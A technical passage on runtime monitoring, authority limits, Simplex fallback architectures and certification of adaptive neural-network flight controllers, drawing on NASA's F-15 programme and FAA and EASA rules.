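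Rejecting a suspect sensor is also risky, as the X-15's yaw gyroscope showed. A damaged aircraft may move in ways its designers thought impossible for a healthy one, so a threshold set for normal flight is most likely to reject good sensors when the pilot most needs them. MCAS could safely switch itself off when its sensors disagreed, because the 737 MAX didn't need it in ordinary flight, but a network that is keeping a damaged aircraft stable cannot safely be switched off. For the damaged plant dx/dt = 3.5x + u, which the baseline alone cannot stabilise, a monitor that disconnected the network over a sensor disagreement would cause a loss of control.

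## Limiting and monitoring the network in operation

Disconnecting a suspect network is the most drastic protection. A milder one leaves the network connected but sets an authority limit, a cap on the size or rate of change of its correction.

### A cap on the correction

Suppose the network in the running example may output any correction n between -0.1 and 0.1. With the baseline controller u = -3x, the tilt obeys

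dx/dt = -2x + n.

When the tilt exceeds 0.05 in either direction, the term -2x outweighs the largest n that the cap allows, so the tilt shrinks. From a tilt of 1, the vehicle comes within 0.07 of level in two seconds, and the excess over 0.05 keeps shrinking after that. For a cap c and a baseline gain K, the long-run bound on the tilt is c/(K - 1).

The only fact about the network that this argument relies on is the cap, so it holds whether the weights are frozen or adapting, and even if the network is badly trained or the processor outputs nonsense. But the argument depends heavily on the rest of the vehicle.

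The bound relies on a correct plant model. If the real plant is dx/dt = 1.8x + u, the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.083. With the original plant, a steady wind of 0.4 raises the bound to 0.25.

The actuator also needs spare range. Suppose it can deliver only commands between -1 and 1, and the pilot is holding a tilt of 0.97, which takes a steady command of -0.97. A correction of +0.1 then pushes the tilt past 1, where even the strongest command can't bring it back.

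Above all, the baseline loop has to be stable by itself. The baseline controller reduces the damaged plant dx/dt = 3.5x + u to dx/dt = 0.5x + n, which is still unstable without the network's correction n. A network capped at 0.1 can return this vehicle to level only from tilts below 0.2. Above 0.2, the tilt grows whatever the network does. A larger fixed cap would help after severe damage, but it would also let a faulty network do more harm to an undamaged vehicle. Recovering from a tilt of 1 would take a cap above 0.5, which would let a faulty network hold an undamaged vehicle more than 0.25 away from level.

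### The F-15's floating limiter

On NASA's F-15, the network needed a lot of authority to compensate for a jammed tail surface, but it ran on a single research processor. The conventional control laws and the safety monitors ran on the aircraft's flight computers, which had four redundant channels.

NASA's first monitor compared the aircraft's motion with two sets of fixed ranges, the wider of which ended at 5 g. In the simulated nose-up hardover described earlier, it reacted too late, and the aircraft still reached about 10.5 g. With the floating limiter, the peak was about 2.3 g.

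The floating limiter acts on the network's command before the aircraft responds. It keeps a window around the command, with an upper and a lower edge. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the actuators can follow. The window re-centres on the command, but only at a slow drift rate. A command that moves back and forth within the window passes unchanged. One that keeps moving in the same direction faster than the drift rate reaches an edge, and the limiter then holds it to that rate. A persistence counter starts, and a signal stops the network from learning. If the command is still held at the edge when the counter runs out, the limiter disconnects the network.

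With the settings that Larson and colleagues list, the limiter lets through little of a hardover. In pitch, the network commands an angular acceleration, in degrees per second squared. The window's width is given as 52, the counter runs for 0.10 seconds, and just after a jam at trim the window drifts by 50 every second. If 52 is the distance from the centre to each edge, then when the command jumps from 0 to 200, the limiter lets through 52 at once and 57 by the time it disconnects the command.

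A slow fault, such as a command that grew by 50 every second, would never press against the edge. Only the older range monitor or an outer limit of 300, which the command would reach after six seconds, would stop it, so the aircraft needed both monitors.

A window tight enough for normal flight would also have disconnected a healthy network just as it began to compensate for a failure. NASA therefore used a very slow drift rate before a failure, a faster one for the three seconds after it, and another once the aircraft had settled. The rates also depended on the failure. In roll, the final rate was 100 after a canard failure and 850 after one of the 4-degree jams. The flight computer could select the right rate because it had created the failure, but nobody would know which rate to use on an aircraft with real damage.

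Even with these settings, the limiter sometimes disconnected a working network in the simulator, usually because of the pitch command. The team responded by replaying recorded pilot inputs, which changed the test but not the limiter. The limiter might still have disconnected the network in flight if a pilot had compensated less than the recorded pilots did. It also restricted the pilot, who could not pull the stick back faster than the window drifted.

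Disconnecting the network also removes whatever useful correction it was making. If the network in the running example has gradually learned to cancel a steady push of 0.8, disconnecting it lets the vehicle drift to a tilt of 0.4.

### Simplex and the moment to switch

The F-15's arrangement is a form of runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor restricts or replaces an untrusted controller during operation. The best-known design is Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, which he described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) presents it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on critical systems and to update control software while it was running.

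A Simplex system contains an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple trusted fallback and a monitor that switches between them. With a corrective network, the untrusted controller is the baseline plus the network, and the natural fallback is the baseline alone.

The switching rule is the difficult part. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no limit from safe states, from which the vehicle can stay within its limits from then on. A car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is not safe because it cannot stop in time. In the running example, with commands between -1 and 1, a tilt of 1.1 may break no limit, but no command can reverse it. The recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep the vehicle safe, ends at a tilt of 1.

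Because the monitor checks only at intervals, it has to switch before the vehicle reaches the edge of the recoverable set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common rule for this, shrinking the set by the greatest distance the state can travel between checks. Near a tilt of 1, a network command of +1 raises the tilt by 2 per second. With a check every 0.05 seconds, the monitor must switch at 0.9. If the actuator takes another 0.15 seconds to respond, it must switch at 0.6. The F-15's first monitor acted too late because it had no such margin.

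Engineers can compute the recoverable set before flight. Sha's design used an ellipse, according to *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021). In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues derive the set from barrier functions of the kind that verifiers check. For complicated vehicles, such sets are hard to compute and often much smaller than they need to be. The alternative is to simulate the fallback from the current state during flight and switch to it when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. Hobbs and colleagues note that this copes better with a changing environment, but that the prediction becomes less reliable the farther ahead it runs. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing fallback designs for setting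 no deadline by which the vehicle must be back on course.

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. If it does so as soon as the tilt drops below 0.9, a network stuck at +1 pushes the tilt back up, and the two controllers alternate many times a second. A latched monitor avoids this by keeping the fallback in control until the vehicle meets a separate condition, such as a tilt below 0.3. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), which applies Simplex to learned controllers, requires the system to be both safe and stable before the switch back.

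Simplex can fail to protect even an undamaged vehicle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor, nothing triggers the switch to the fallback. A fallback that reads the same faulty sensor as the network also does not protect against that sensor's errors.

Unnecessary switches can outnumber necessary ones. If the network endangers the aircraft once in 10,000 hours and the monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, then 100 out of every 101 switches take control from a network that was working properly. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant, Neural Simplex, that reduces unnecessary switches by passing some information from the safe controller to the complex one.

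### Flight experience with Auto GCAS

The most relevant flight experience comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on American fighters in 2014. It guards against errors by the pilot, who takes the place of the untrusted controller. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

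Hobbs and colleagues attribute much of the system's acceptance to its restraint. On the F-16 it has a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull, which pilots already know. It predicts the path the aircraft would take during that manoeuvre and acts only when the path meets the terrain plus a buffer. In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable, to find out how late the system had to act to avoid annoying them. The designers then required the system to wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would be too late. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

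The 2016 rescue shows that runtime assurance can work on an aircraft whose behaviour its designers know well, but it provides no evidence about damaged aircraft. Auto GCAS's requirements put "do no harm" ahead of preventing collisions, so it does not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, if the aircraft is too slow or if its angle of attack is too high. These rules are sensible when they leave control with a pilot who is usually conscious, but would be less so if they left it with a network that might be about to fail.

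### Filters that change the command as little as possible

A Simplex monitor leaves the command alone until it replaces it entirely. A barrier-function filter makes smaller changes, and makes them earlier. Suppose the tilt must never exceed 0.5. The filter allows the tilt to approach this limit only at a speed proportional to the remaining distance:

x + u ≤ 2(0.5 - x), or u ≤ 1 - 3x.

At a tilt of 0.4, the filter allows a command of at most -0.2. If the combined command from the baseline and the network is -0.6, the filter passes it on unchanged. If the combined command is 0, the filter sends -0.2, the closest permitted value. A Simplex monitor with the same limit, checking every 0.05 seconds, would not intervene until the tilt reached 0.425, and would then switch to the full opposite command of -1. The filter's smoother action is easier on actuators and passengers, but it usually takes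 more computation.

The filter computes the command from the plant model, so it can fail when the model is wrong. If the real plant is dx/dt = 1.8x + u, the filter permits a command of -0.5 at the limit, where the tilt is still rising by 0.4 per second, and the vehicle exceeds the limit. The designer can subtract a margin of 0.4 from the largest permitted command, which gives u ≤ 0.6 - 3x. This keeps both plants within the limit, but it also prevents an undamaged vehicle from tilting beyond 0.3.

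*Neural Barriers* aims to recover the lost space by learning the mismatch in flight and allowing a margin only for the remaining prediction error. In the drone flights described earlier, the worst-performing version with a network started training after about 4 seconds of data and broke the distance limit 1.43 per cent of the time. When training started after 20 seconds of data, the figure was 0.38 per cent, so more data may help.

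The flights used a smaller margin than the method's theorem requires, and the simulations show why. With one obstacle and a disturbance that changed over time, the robot stayed on average 0.36 metres from the obstacle with the smaller margin, 1.59 metres with a conventional worst-case filter and 2.62 metres with the theorem's margin. In that test, the theorem's margin added more distance than the learning had removed. With a steady pull towards the obstacle, the theorem's margin let the robot stay closer than the worst-case filter did, at 1.10 metres against 1.61. The robot did not hit the obstacle in simulation with any of these versions.

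### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and a changed plant

A monitor can also check whether the network's inputs resemble its training data, as the limiter in the Northrop Grumman patent did. Such a check can act before a wrong output has any effect. But someone has to set a threshold for how unfamiliar an input may be, usually from tests, and Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold found by testing is not a formal guarantee.

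The correction can also be wrong when the inputs are familiar. In an earlier example, a network cancelled extra aerodynamic damping and then destabilised the vehicle when the damping faded. The tilts were the same as in the training data, so an input monitor would have raised no alarm.

A much stricter check is possible when engineers have a complete table of right answers. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained small networks to replace the large tables behind two simplified collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. They compared each network with its table at every grid point and stored the right answer wherever the network was wrong. In operation, the software checks the stored answers first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combined system is therefore correct at every grid point, though the comparison does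 not cover the inputs in between. In the best configurations, the networks were right for at least 97 per cent of the entries, and the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. A corrective network can't have such a table, because the right correction depends on damage that has not happened yet.

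A more useful monitor for a changed plant compares the vehicle's motion with the model's prediction. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) estimates the difference and smooths out its fast fluctuations. If the running example's coefficient changes from 1 to 1.8, the estimate is a smoothed version of 0.8x. The estimate accounts for the command actually sent, so wrong commands from the network do not affect it.

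Wang and colleagues simulated a failure that roughly tripled the disturbances on a simple aircraft model. The monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of 5,000 runs with different starting states and failure times. Every run contained the same failure, so this is not a detection rate for damage in general. When they made the disturbance oscillate 150 times a second, too fast for the smoothing filter, the monitor missed it. An ordinary envelope check would have to catch the problem later.

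The monitor can also miss damage during quiet flight, while the tilt is small. Suppose gusts reach 0.1 in the running example, so the designer sets the alarm threshold at 0.1. If damage raises the coefficient to 3.5, an unfavourable gust can keep the alarm from going off until the tilt reaches 0.08. With only the baseline controller in use, the tilt then takes only about 2.5 seconds to grow to 0.29, beyond which a command limited to 1 can't reverse it.

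### When the aircraft is damaged

All of these protections have the same problem, because engineers designed the fallback and the monitor using a model of the aircraft, and a corrective network is most useful when the aircraft no longer behaves like that model. The table shows results for the earlier Simplex monitor, which switches at a tilt of 0.9, on three versions of the plant. Commands lie between -1 and 1.

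| Plant | Tilt below which a full command can recover | Effect of the baseline u = -3x below that tilt | Switch at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = x + u | 1.00 | Returns to level | In time |
| dx/dt = 1.8x + u | 0.56 | Returns to level | Too late |
| dx/dt = 3.5x + u | 0.29 | Tilt keeps growing | Too late |

In the middle row, the fallback still works, but the vehicle is lost because the monitor doesn't trigger until the vehicle reaches a tilt that only an undamaged one could recover from. A test of the fallback alone would miss this problem.

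Any assurance for a damaged aircraft has to assume something about the damage. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, thinks a useful assumption is almost impossible to state. For example, part of a control surface may have come off cleanly, or it may still be flapping. An aircraft could use a conventional controller until damage occurs and then change to an adaptive one, but Rushby considers an automatic changeover "impossible to certify" and believes that pilots would never use a manual one.

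Simplex, in which a certified controller limits the adaptive one, still has the changeover problem after damage. The limits must then be removed, and that requires a decision that the aircraft is damaged. Rushby also questions whether adaptive control is needed. Its supporters often cite the DC-10 that lost its hydraulics at Sioux City and the 737 whose rudder went hard over near Pittsburgh, but in both cases Rushby would prefer to improve the aircraft.

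Wang and colleagues offer the most developed reply, a fallback that can handle damage. It subtracts the estimated mismatch from its own command. In the running example with a coefficient of 3.5, this brings small tilts back to level, which the plain baseline can't do. They prove that the state stays in a safe region through a series of failures, provided the failures are far enough apart and the designer knows in advance how large the mismatch can be. The proof excludes sensor and actuator failures, so it would not cover the F-15's jammed stabilator. The safe region must also be small enough for the fallback to recover from the worst damage the design allows for. If that includes a coefficient of 3.5, the monitor has to keep the vehicle within 0.29 of level, even when the vehicle is undamaged and could recover from nearly 1.

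When RSimplex detects physical damage, it switches from the untrusted controller to the fallback, which removes a corrective network in the situation it is meant to handle. The vehicle can survive without the network if the fallback can handle the damage, although it might fly better with the network, but otherwise the switch does not help.

Rushby himself proposes a more modest use for adaptive controllers. On an undamaged aircraft, one could improve trim and reduce the number of separately tuned controllers, with crude but safe conventional controllers as a safeguard. The crew or the system could switch off this safeguard in what Rushby calls "Hail Mary" situations, when the aircraft is probably lost anyway.

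A calculation with invented but plausible numbers supports this. Suppose an unguarded network would destroy a healthy aircraft once in 100,000 hours, and damage that only the network could overcome occurs once in 10 million hours. Without a guardrail, the network would destroy 100 aircraft for each one it might save. Now suppose the guardrail works on healthy aircraft, but false damage alarms switch it off for one hour in every 1,000. The network then destroys one healthy aircraft in 100 million hours and could save up to ten damaged ones in the same time. On these figures, the changeover does not have to be perfect, which weakens Rushby's objection to an automatic one. The calculation fails if the network's own faults tend to set off the damage alarm, because the guardrail would then be off when the network failed on a healthy aircraft. An alarm that wrong commands do not trigger, like that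 of Wang and colleagues, would help, but nobody has shown that one works on a damaged full-size aircraft.

The F-15 programme could not provide that evidence, because its safety rules, including the 4-degree limit on jams, kept the damage within what the fallback could handle. Even with the most severe canard failure in the later flights that Bosworth analysed, disconnecting the network would have left the pilot with a much worse but still stable aircraft.

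## What certification rules require and which evidence they accept

NASA cleared the F-15's learning controller to fly on a research aircraft that had test pilots on board and a conventional controller to fall back on. An airliner needs a certificate from a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). To get one, the manufacturer has to show that each system does its job and that dangerous failures are rare enough.

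### From failure targets to lines of code

Engineers begin with a safety assessment, in which they list the ways each function could fail, including by producing a wrong output, and judge the worst effect of each failure on the aircraft. That effect determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly the manufacturer must develop the software, on a scale from level A to level E. The table gives the usual figures for large passenger aircraft. It omits level E, which is for failures that don't affect safety.

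| Worst effect | Target rate per flight hour | Software level | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Below 1 in 1 billion | A | Every statement and decision, and each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million | B | Every statement and decision |
| Major | Below 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor | Below 1 in 1,000 | D | No requirement |

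The main standard for flight software is DO-178C. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) explains that regulators accept such industry standards as one way of complying with the law, but not the only way. DO-178C requires more work and more independent checking at the higher levels, rather than converting the target into a failure rate for the program. Software fails when a particular input triggers a mistake in the design, rather than from wear, and engineers have no agreed method of predicting how often that will happen.

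The baseline controller of the running example shows what this work involves. Suppose the vehicle must halve any tilt within 0.35 seconds. Engineers turn this into a requirement for the control loop, dx/dt = -2x. The plant is dx/dt = x + u, so the command must be u = -3x, and a programmer writes a line of code that multiplies the measured tilt by -3. A reviewer can trace that line back to the 0.35 seconds. A tester feeds in a tilt of 1 and expects a command of -3. A coverage tool records which code the tests ran. Code that no test ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there.

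### Where a corrective network does not fit

Adding the frozen network 0.5 tanh(5x) to this controller introduces a weight, 5, that came from training and can't be traced to any requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) identifies this as the basic difficulty. In a conventional design, engineers derive each lower-level requirement from the one above it and can explain the connection. In a trained network, the lowest level consists of perhaps thousands of weights, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves.

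Code coverage doesn't help either. A single test at a tilt of 1 runs the network's only line, so coverage is complete. The network would also pass a test that its output never exceeds 0.5. Yet it destabilised the vehicle around level flight in an earlier example. If training had produced a 2 instead of the 5, the vehicle would be stable, but the code and its coverage would be identical, because the fault is in a number. Larger networks have the same problem. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

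Coverage would not reveal a wrong gain in a conventional controller either, because a gain is also only a number. But an engineer could recognize the error by comparing the gain with the calculation behind it, such as finding a 1 where the calculation called for a 3, whereas a trained weight has no such calculation to compare it with.

Online adaptation also means that the program in flight has different weights from the approved one. The F-15's network updated its weights 80 times a second. Manufacturers normally analyse the effect of every software change and repeat the affected tests, which is impossible at that rate.

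Testing all the possible weights in advance is also impossible. With only three values for each of the F-15's 23 weights, there are 94 billion combinations, which would take about 3,000 years to test at one per second. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the tester may not know what result to expect, because the correct output depends on what the network has learned. In the running example, final weights of -0.3 and -0.8 were both consistent with the stability proof but give different outputs at the same tilt.

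### The hours a test would need

A manufacturer might hope to avoid these problems by ignoring the code and flying the aircraft until the record speaks for itself. The 3/T rule used earlier for drone flights comes from the chance of flying T hours without a failure, which is e^(-λT) for a constant failure rate λ. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, this chance has to fall to 5 per cent:

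T = -ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3/λ.

For a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, T is about 3 billion hours. One aircraft flying nonstop would need 340,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. A single failure during that time would raise the required total to 4.7 billion hours.

The test is also very likely to reject a good design. An aircraft that just meets the target, failing once in a billion hours on average, has only a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would have to be about 28 times safer than the target. Any change to the software that could affect the result would restart the count.

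A thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, would supply the hours in about four months. But the result covers only failures that the simulator can reproduce, however many hours it runs. NASA's simulator, for example, did not reveal the roll oscillation that one F-15 pilot experienced in flight.

For a network meant to handle damage, engineers can split the target into parts. Suppose the damage occurs once in 10 million flight hours. The network can then fail in no more than one damaged aircraft in 100 if the combined rate is to stay at one in a billion. Showing that takes only 299 trials without a failure. But the trials have to be a fair sample of the damage that will occur, which is difficult because nobody has a list to sample from. The network must also do no harm during the other 9,999,999 hours, and showing that still takes the 3 billion hours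 of testing.

A monitor can divide that part of the target too. If the network misbehaves once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one such event in 100,000, the combined rate is again one in a billion hours. Engineers could support these figures with a large but feasible test programme: 30,000 hours of testing and about 300,000 deliberate faults, all of which the monitor must catch.

However, the multiplication assumes that the network and the monitor fail independently. Suppose one network failure in 1,000 comes from a sensor fault that also misleads the monitor. Dangerous failures then occur at least once in 10 million hours, 100 times the target rate. Testing the two parts separately would not reveal this shared weakness, so the manufacturer needs to analyze what they have in common.

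No manufacturer has tested conventional flight software for 3 billion hours before approval either. Regulators accept the DO-178C process because engineers can inspect the reasoning behind the code and because aircraft with software developed this way have a very good safety record. Corrective networks have neither advantage yet, so a manufacturer has to offer other evidence.

### What studies of adaptive control proposed

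*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) is a study for NASA by Rockwell Collins and Smart Information Flow Technologies. It traces the conflict between civil certification and adaptive control to the assumption that engineers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before anyone operates it. An adaptive controller is useful mainly when the aircraft behaves in a way that the engineers did not specify.

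Wilkinson and colleagues studied the question for the FAA in two stages, one at NASA's Langley Research Center and one at Honeywell. They concluded that adaptive systems vary too much for a general answer and chose one example. It is a flight controller that learns continuously but uses what it has learned only when the pilot or a health-monitoring system triggers it. They then set five safety objectives for it:

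- The learning and the control loop must be stable and must converge, which engineers show before approval.
- They must remain so in operation, where monitors watch for broken assumptions and a recovery function takes over if necessary.
- The adaptive part must control the aircraft only when this is appropriate.
- Switching it on or off must not jolt the aircraft dangerously.
- It must not learn from noise, or drift away from a good solution while the aircraft's motion carries little information.

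These objectives cover most of the failures described in earlier sections, but some of the suggested techniques conflict. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest a dead zone on the inputs for the last objective, but on the F-15 a dead zone prevented the network from correcting a roll oscillation. A manufacturer who lists a dead zone as evidence for one objective therefore has to show that it does not prevent the system from meeting another.

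The trigger has a similar weakness. Because the system learns in the background, useful values may be ready when it switches on, but values learned before an accident describe the undamaged aircraft. Someone or something must also determine that damage has occurred, and Rushby considers this changeover impossible to certify if it is automatic.

Wilkinson and colleagues also consider it essential that the tracking error converge almost to zero and that the adjustable values stay within ranges that guarantee stability. In the running example, the healthy plant dx/dt = x + u is stable for any weight below 2, and the damaged plant dx/dt = 3.5x + u for any weight below -0.5. A range from -1 to -0.6 is therefore safe for both, but a controller with its weight fixed anywhere in that range would also be stable for both. If every permitted weight has to be stable for every expected kind of damage,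 adaptation can improve the aircraft's response but isn't needed to keep it stable. This requirement makes certification easier but removes much of the reason for using a learning network.

Wilkinson and colleagues propose three steps to show that the objectives are met. The manufacturer first builds a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Engineers then derive design requirements from the safety case, such as the permitted range of each weight. Finally, they apply DO-178C and its supplements, which allow mathematical analysis to replace some testing. Wilkinson and colleagues think this fits the existing rules without a major change.

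That conclusion is optimistic, given the tools that Wilkinson and colleagues list as missing. Engineers testing ordinary software divide the inputs into groups that the program treats alike and test a few from each group. Wilkinson and colleagues call for a similar way to group learned weights and a way to measure how much of the range of possible weights the tests have covered, but they write that neither technique was known. They also did not finish their table showing how the example controller could meet each objective of DO-178C. The study therefore shows where an approval would fit within the rules, but not that a manufacturer could obtain one.

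Nguyen (2018), presenting NASA's view in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, reports that no regulator had certified adaptive flight-control software for commercial airspace. Nguyen lists five gaps, which Jacklin had identified in 2008: no agreed design requirements, no adequate proofs of stability, no standard simulations for comparing controllers, too few monitoring tools and no certification plan.

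Nguyen's main objection to the existing proofs is that a Lyapunov function can show that a system is stable but not how close it is to instability. The regulations don't require a stability margin. Wilkinson and colleagues note that under these rules a large aircraft must damp its oscillations, which a test pilot can demonstrate. This is reasonable evidence for a fixed controller, because the controller doesn't change after the test. In the earlier example of a drifting weight, the vehicle would pass such a test in the first minute and become unstable later in the flight. An adaptive controller therefore needs a measure of margin more than a fixed one does, even though the law requires the same demonstration for both.

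Nguyen advises using as few adaptive parameters as possible and removing sources of unpredictability, such as random initial weights. The simplest adaptive controller on NASA's F/A-18, which has two parameters, comes closest to following this advice. A deep network that adapts every layer is furthest from it.

### European and American rules in late 2026

Regulators have since concentrated on machine learning in general, and mostly on networks that no longer learn. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, whose weights are fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. A manufacturer can assess a learned network once, then again each time it is retrained. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of a learning system, so the evidence has to cover the learning process itself. It regards this as a research topic and suggests that new regulations may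 be needed, for example to require active monitoring or repeated certification.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and Collins Aerospace, contrast the two regulators' methods. EASA writes general guidance before approving applications. The FAA starts with individual projects, records what it will accept for each in an "issue paper" and expects general standards to follow.

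EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, from March 2024, sets objectives for systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. It is not definitive guidance, but EASA can apply it to certification projects in the meantime. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. A further proposal is meant to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned it for 2026, and it was still to come in September of that year, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). On 3 June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper. According to the agency's announcement (EASA, 2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning, AI based on explicit rules and symbols, and "advanced automation", in which a person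 may not be present.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint document, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, that would do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. The committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee was then still working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

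| Document | Status | Frozen networks | Learning in operation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 02 | Usable, not definitive | Covered, mainly for supervised learning | Not accepted initially | Requires data recording to monitor safe use |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; replies pending in September | Covered, for supervised and unsupervised learning | Not in the announced scope | Part of EASA's general framework |
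| EASA proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning | Not in the announced additions | Part of EASA's general framework |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | Published in 2024 | Covered | Research topic | In-service monitoring; active monitoring suggested for learning systems |
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft | Supervised learning, up to level C | Excluded | Leaves the existing system standards in place |

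Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error, which a designer can do in a simulator before freezing the network and installing it. The residual networks that learned to correct a robot's commands could be approved in this form. The addition of reinforcement learning therefore does not mean that EASA is about to approve networks that learn in flight. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, which will only analyse what ED-324 lacks.

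These documents use "monitoring" in two senses. One is recording how a system performs over months of service so that the manufacturer can find and correct problems. For example, in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks how the operator will detect declining performance or a change in the data after deployment. The other is runtime assurance, which has to restrict a network within a fraction of a second, as in a hardover, when service monitoring would not save the aircraft.

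A runtime monitor written as ordinary software can go through DO-178C like any other program, which is one of its main attractions. Showing that it protects the aircraft is harder, because that depends on the fallback and on the damage. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report on work done between 2021 and 2024, examined runtime assurance among other methods and still recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues thought the existing framework was sufficient. For frozen networks, the FAA expects its regulations to be adequate, but not the current guidance on how to comply with them.

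UL 4600, a standard for autonomous road vehicles first published in 2020, is built around a safety case much like the one Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the standard among the documents that the aviation committee considered. A safety case can accommodate unusual evidence more easily than a fixed list of tests can, but an assessor still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

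### How far current evidence fits a control loop

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one neural network for which the FAA has agreed a method of compliance. Collins Aerospace trained a small network to recommend a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The company gave the FAA a description of the network's operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results. The network received no easier treatment for being only one component of a larger program. This is evidence that the existing process can accommodate a network. But the function is at level D and the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation, whereas a corrective network moves the control surfaces before a pilot could review its output.

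The level of the function matters as much as the kind of network. A network with full authority over an airliner's tail could cause a catastrophe, which would put it at level A. EASA does not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B, and the first issue of ARP6983 covers nothing above level C. An authority limit could lower the level if the safety assessment showed that the worst permitted correction would do little harm. But in the running example, a limit small enough to be harmless on a healthy vehicle could help a badly damaged one recover only from small tilts, so the designs that are easiest to approve are also the least useful after severe damage.

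The regulators also disagree about what to examine. EASA's objectives cover the whole development process, including how engineers select data, train the network and transfer it to the flight computer. The FAA is concerned that ARP6983 concentrates on this process and pays too little attention to the finished network. It has described six characteristics it expects a manufacturer to specify and support with evidence: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data.

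Sensitivity is the most useful of these for a corrective network because it corresponds to the slope k. If the loop in the running example has a delay of 0.15 seconds, the vehicle is stable near level flight for slopes between about -6.8 and 2. Engineers could require a slope between -3 and 1, leaving room for error, and use verification software to check that a frozen network stays within that range. This restores part of the missing traceability because the limit on the slope follows from the plant, the baseline controller and the delay, even though nobody can explain an individual weight.

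Evidence about prediction error is less useful for a corrective network than for one that recommends an altitude. EASA wants a manufacturer to estimate how well a network will perform on data it has not seen, and such an estimate usually assumes that the new data resemble the test data. But a corrective network changes the vehicle's motion and therefore its own future inputs, which may then differ from the test data. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, a network learned its task accurately and still made tracking much worse. A manufacturer could satisfy every objective for the network's accuracy and still have an unsafe aircraft, so the evidence has to cover the behavior of the closed loop.

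### Frozen networks or bounded adaptation

The argument for approving only frozen networks is that the evidence stays valid. If the weights don't change, a computed bound or a flight test still applies the next day, and engineers can reproduce a fault after an accident. Wilkinson and colleagues report a frozen network for measuring fuel. An analysis showed that its output was well behaved between the tested points as well as at them. They would also require proof that the learning function is switched off, so that the network can't start adapting by accident.

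Freezing a network does not make it safe, however, and a frozen network cannot correct itself when the aircraft changes. If the aircraft loses damping and the training data did not include that loss, a slowly adapting weight might be safer than a fixed weight that is wrong.

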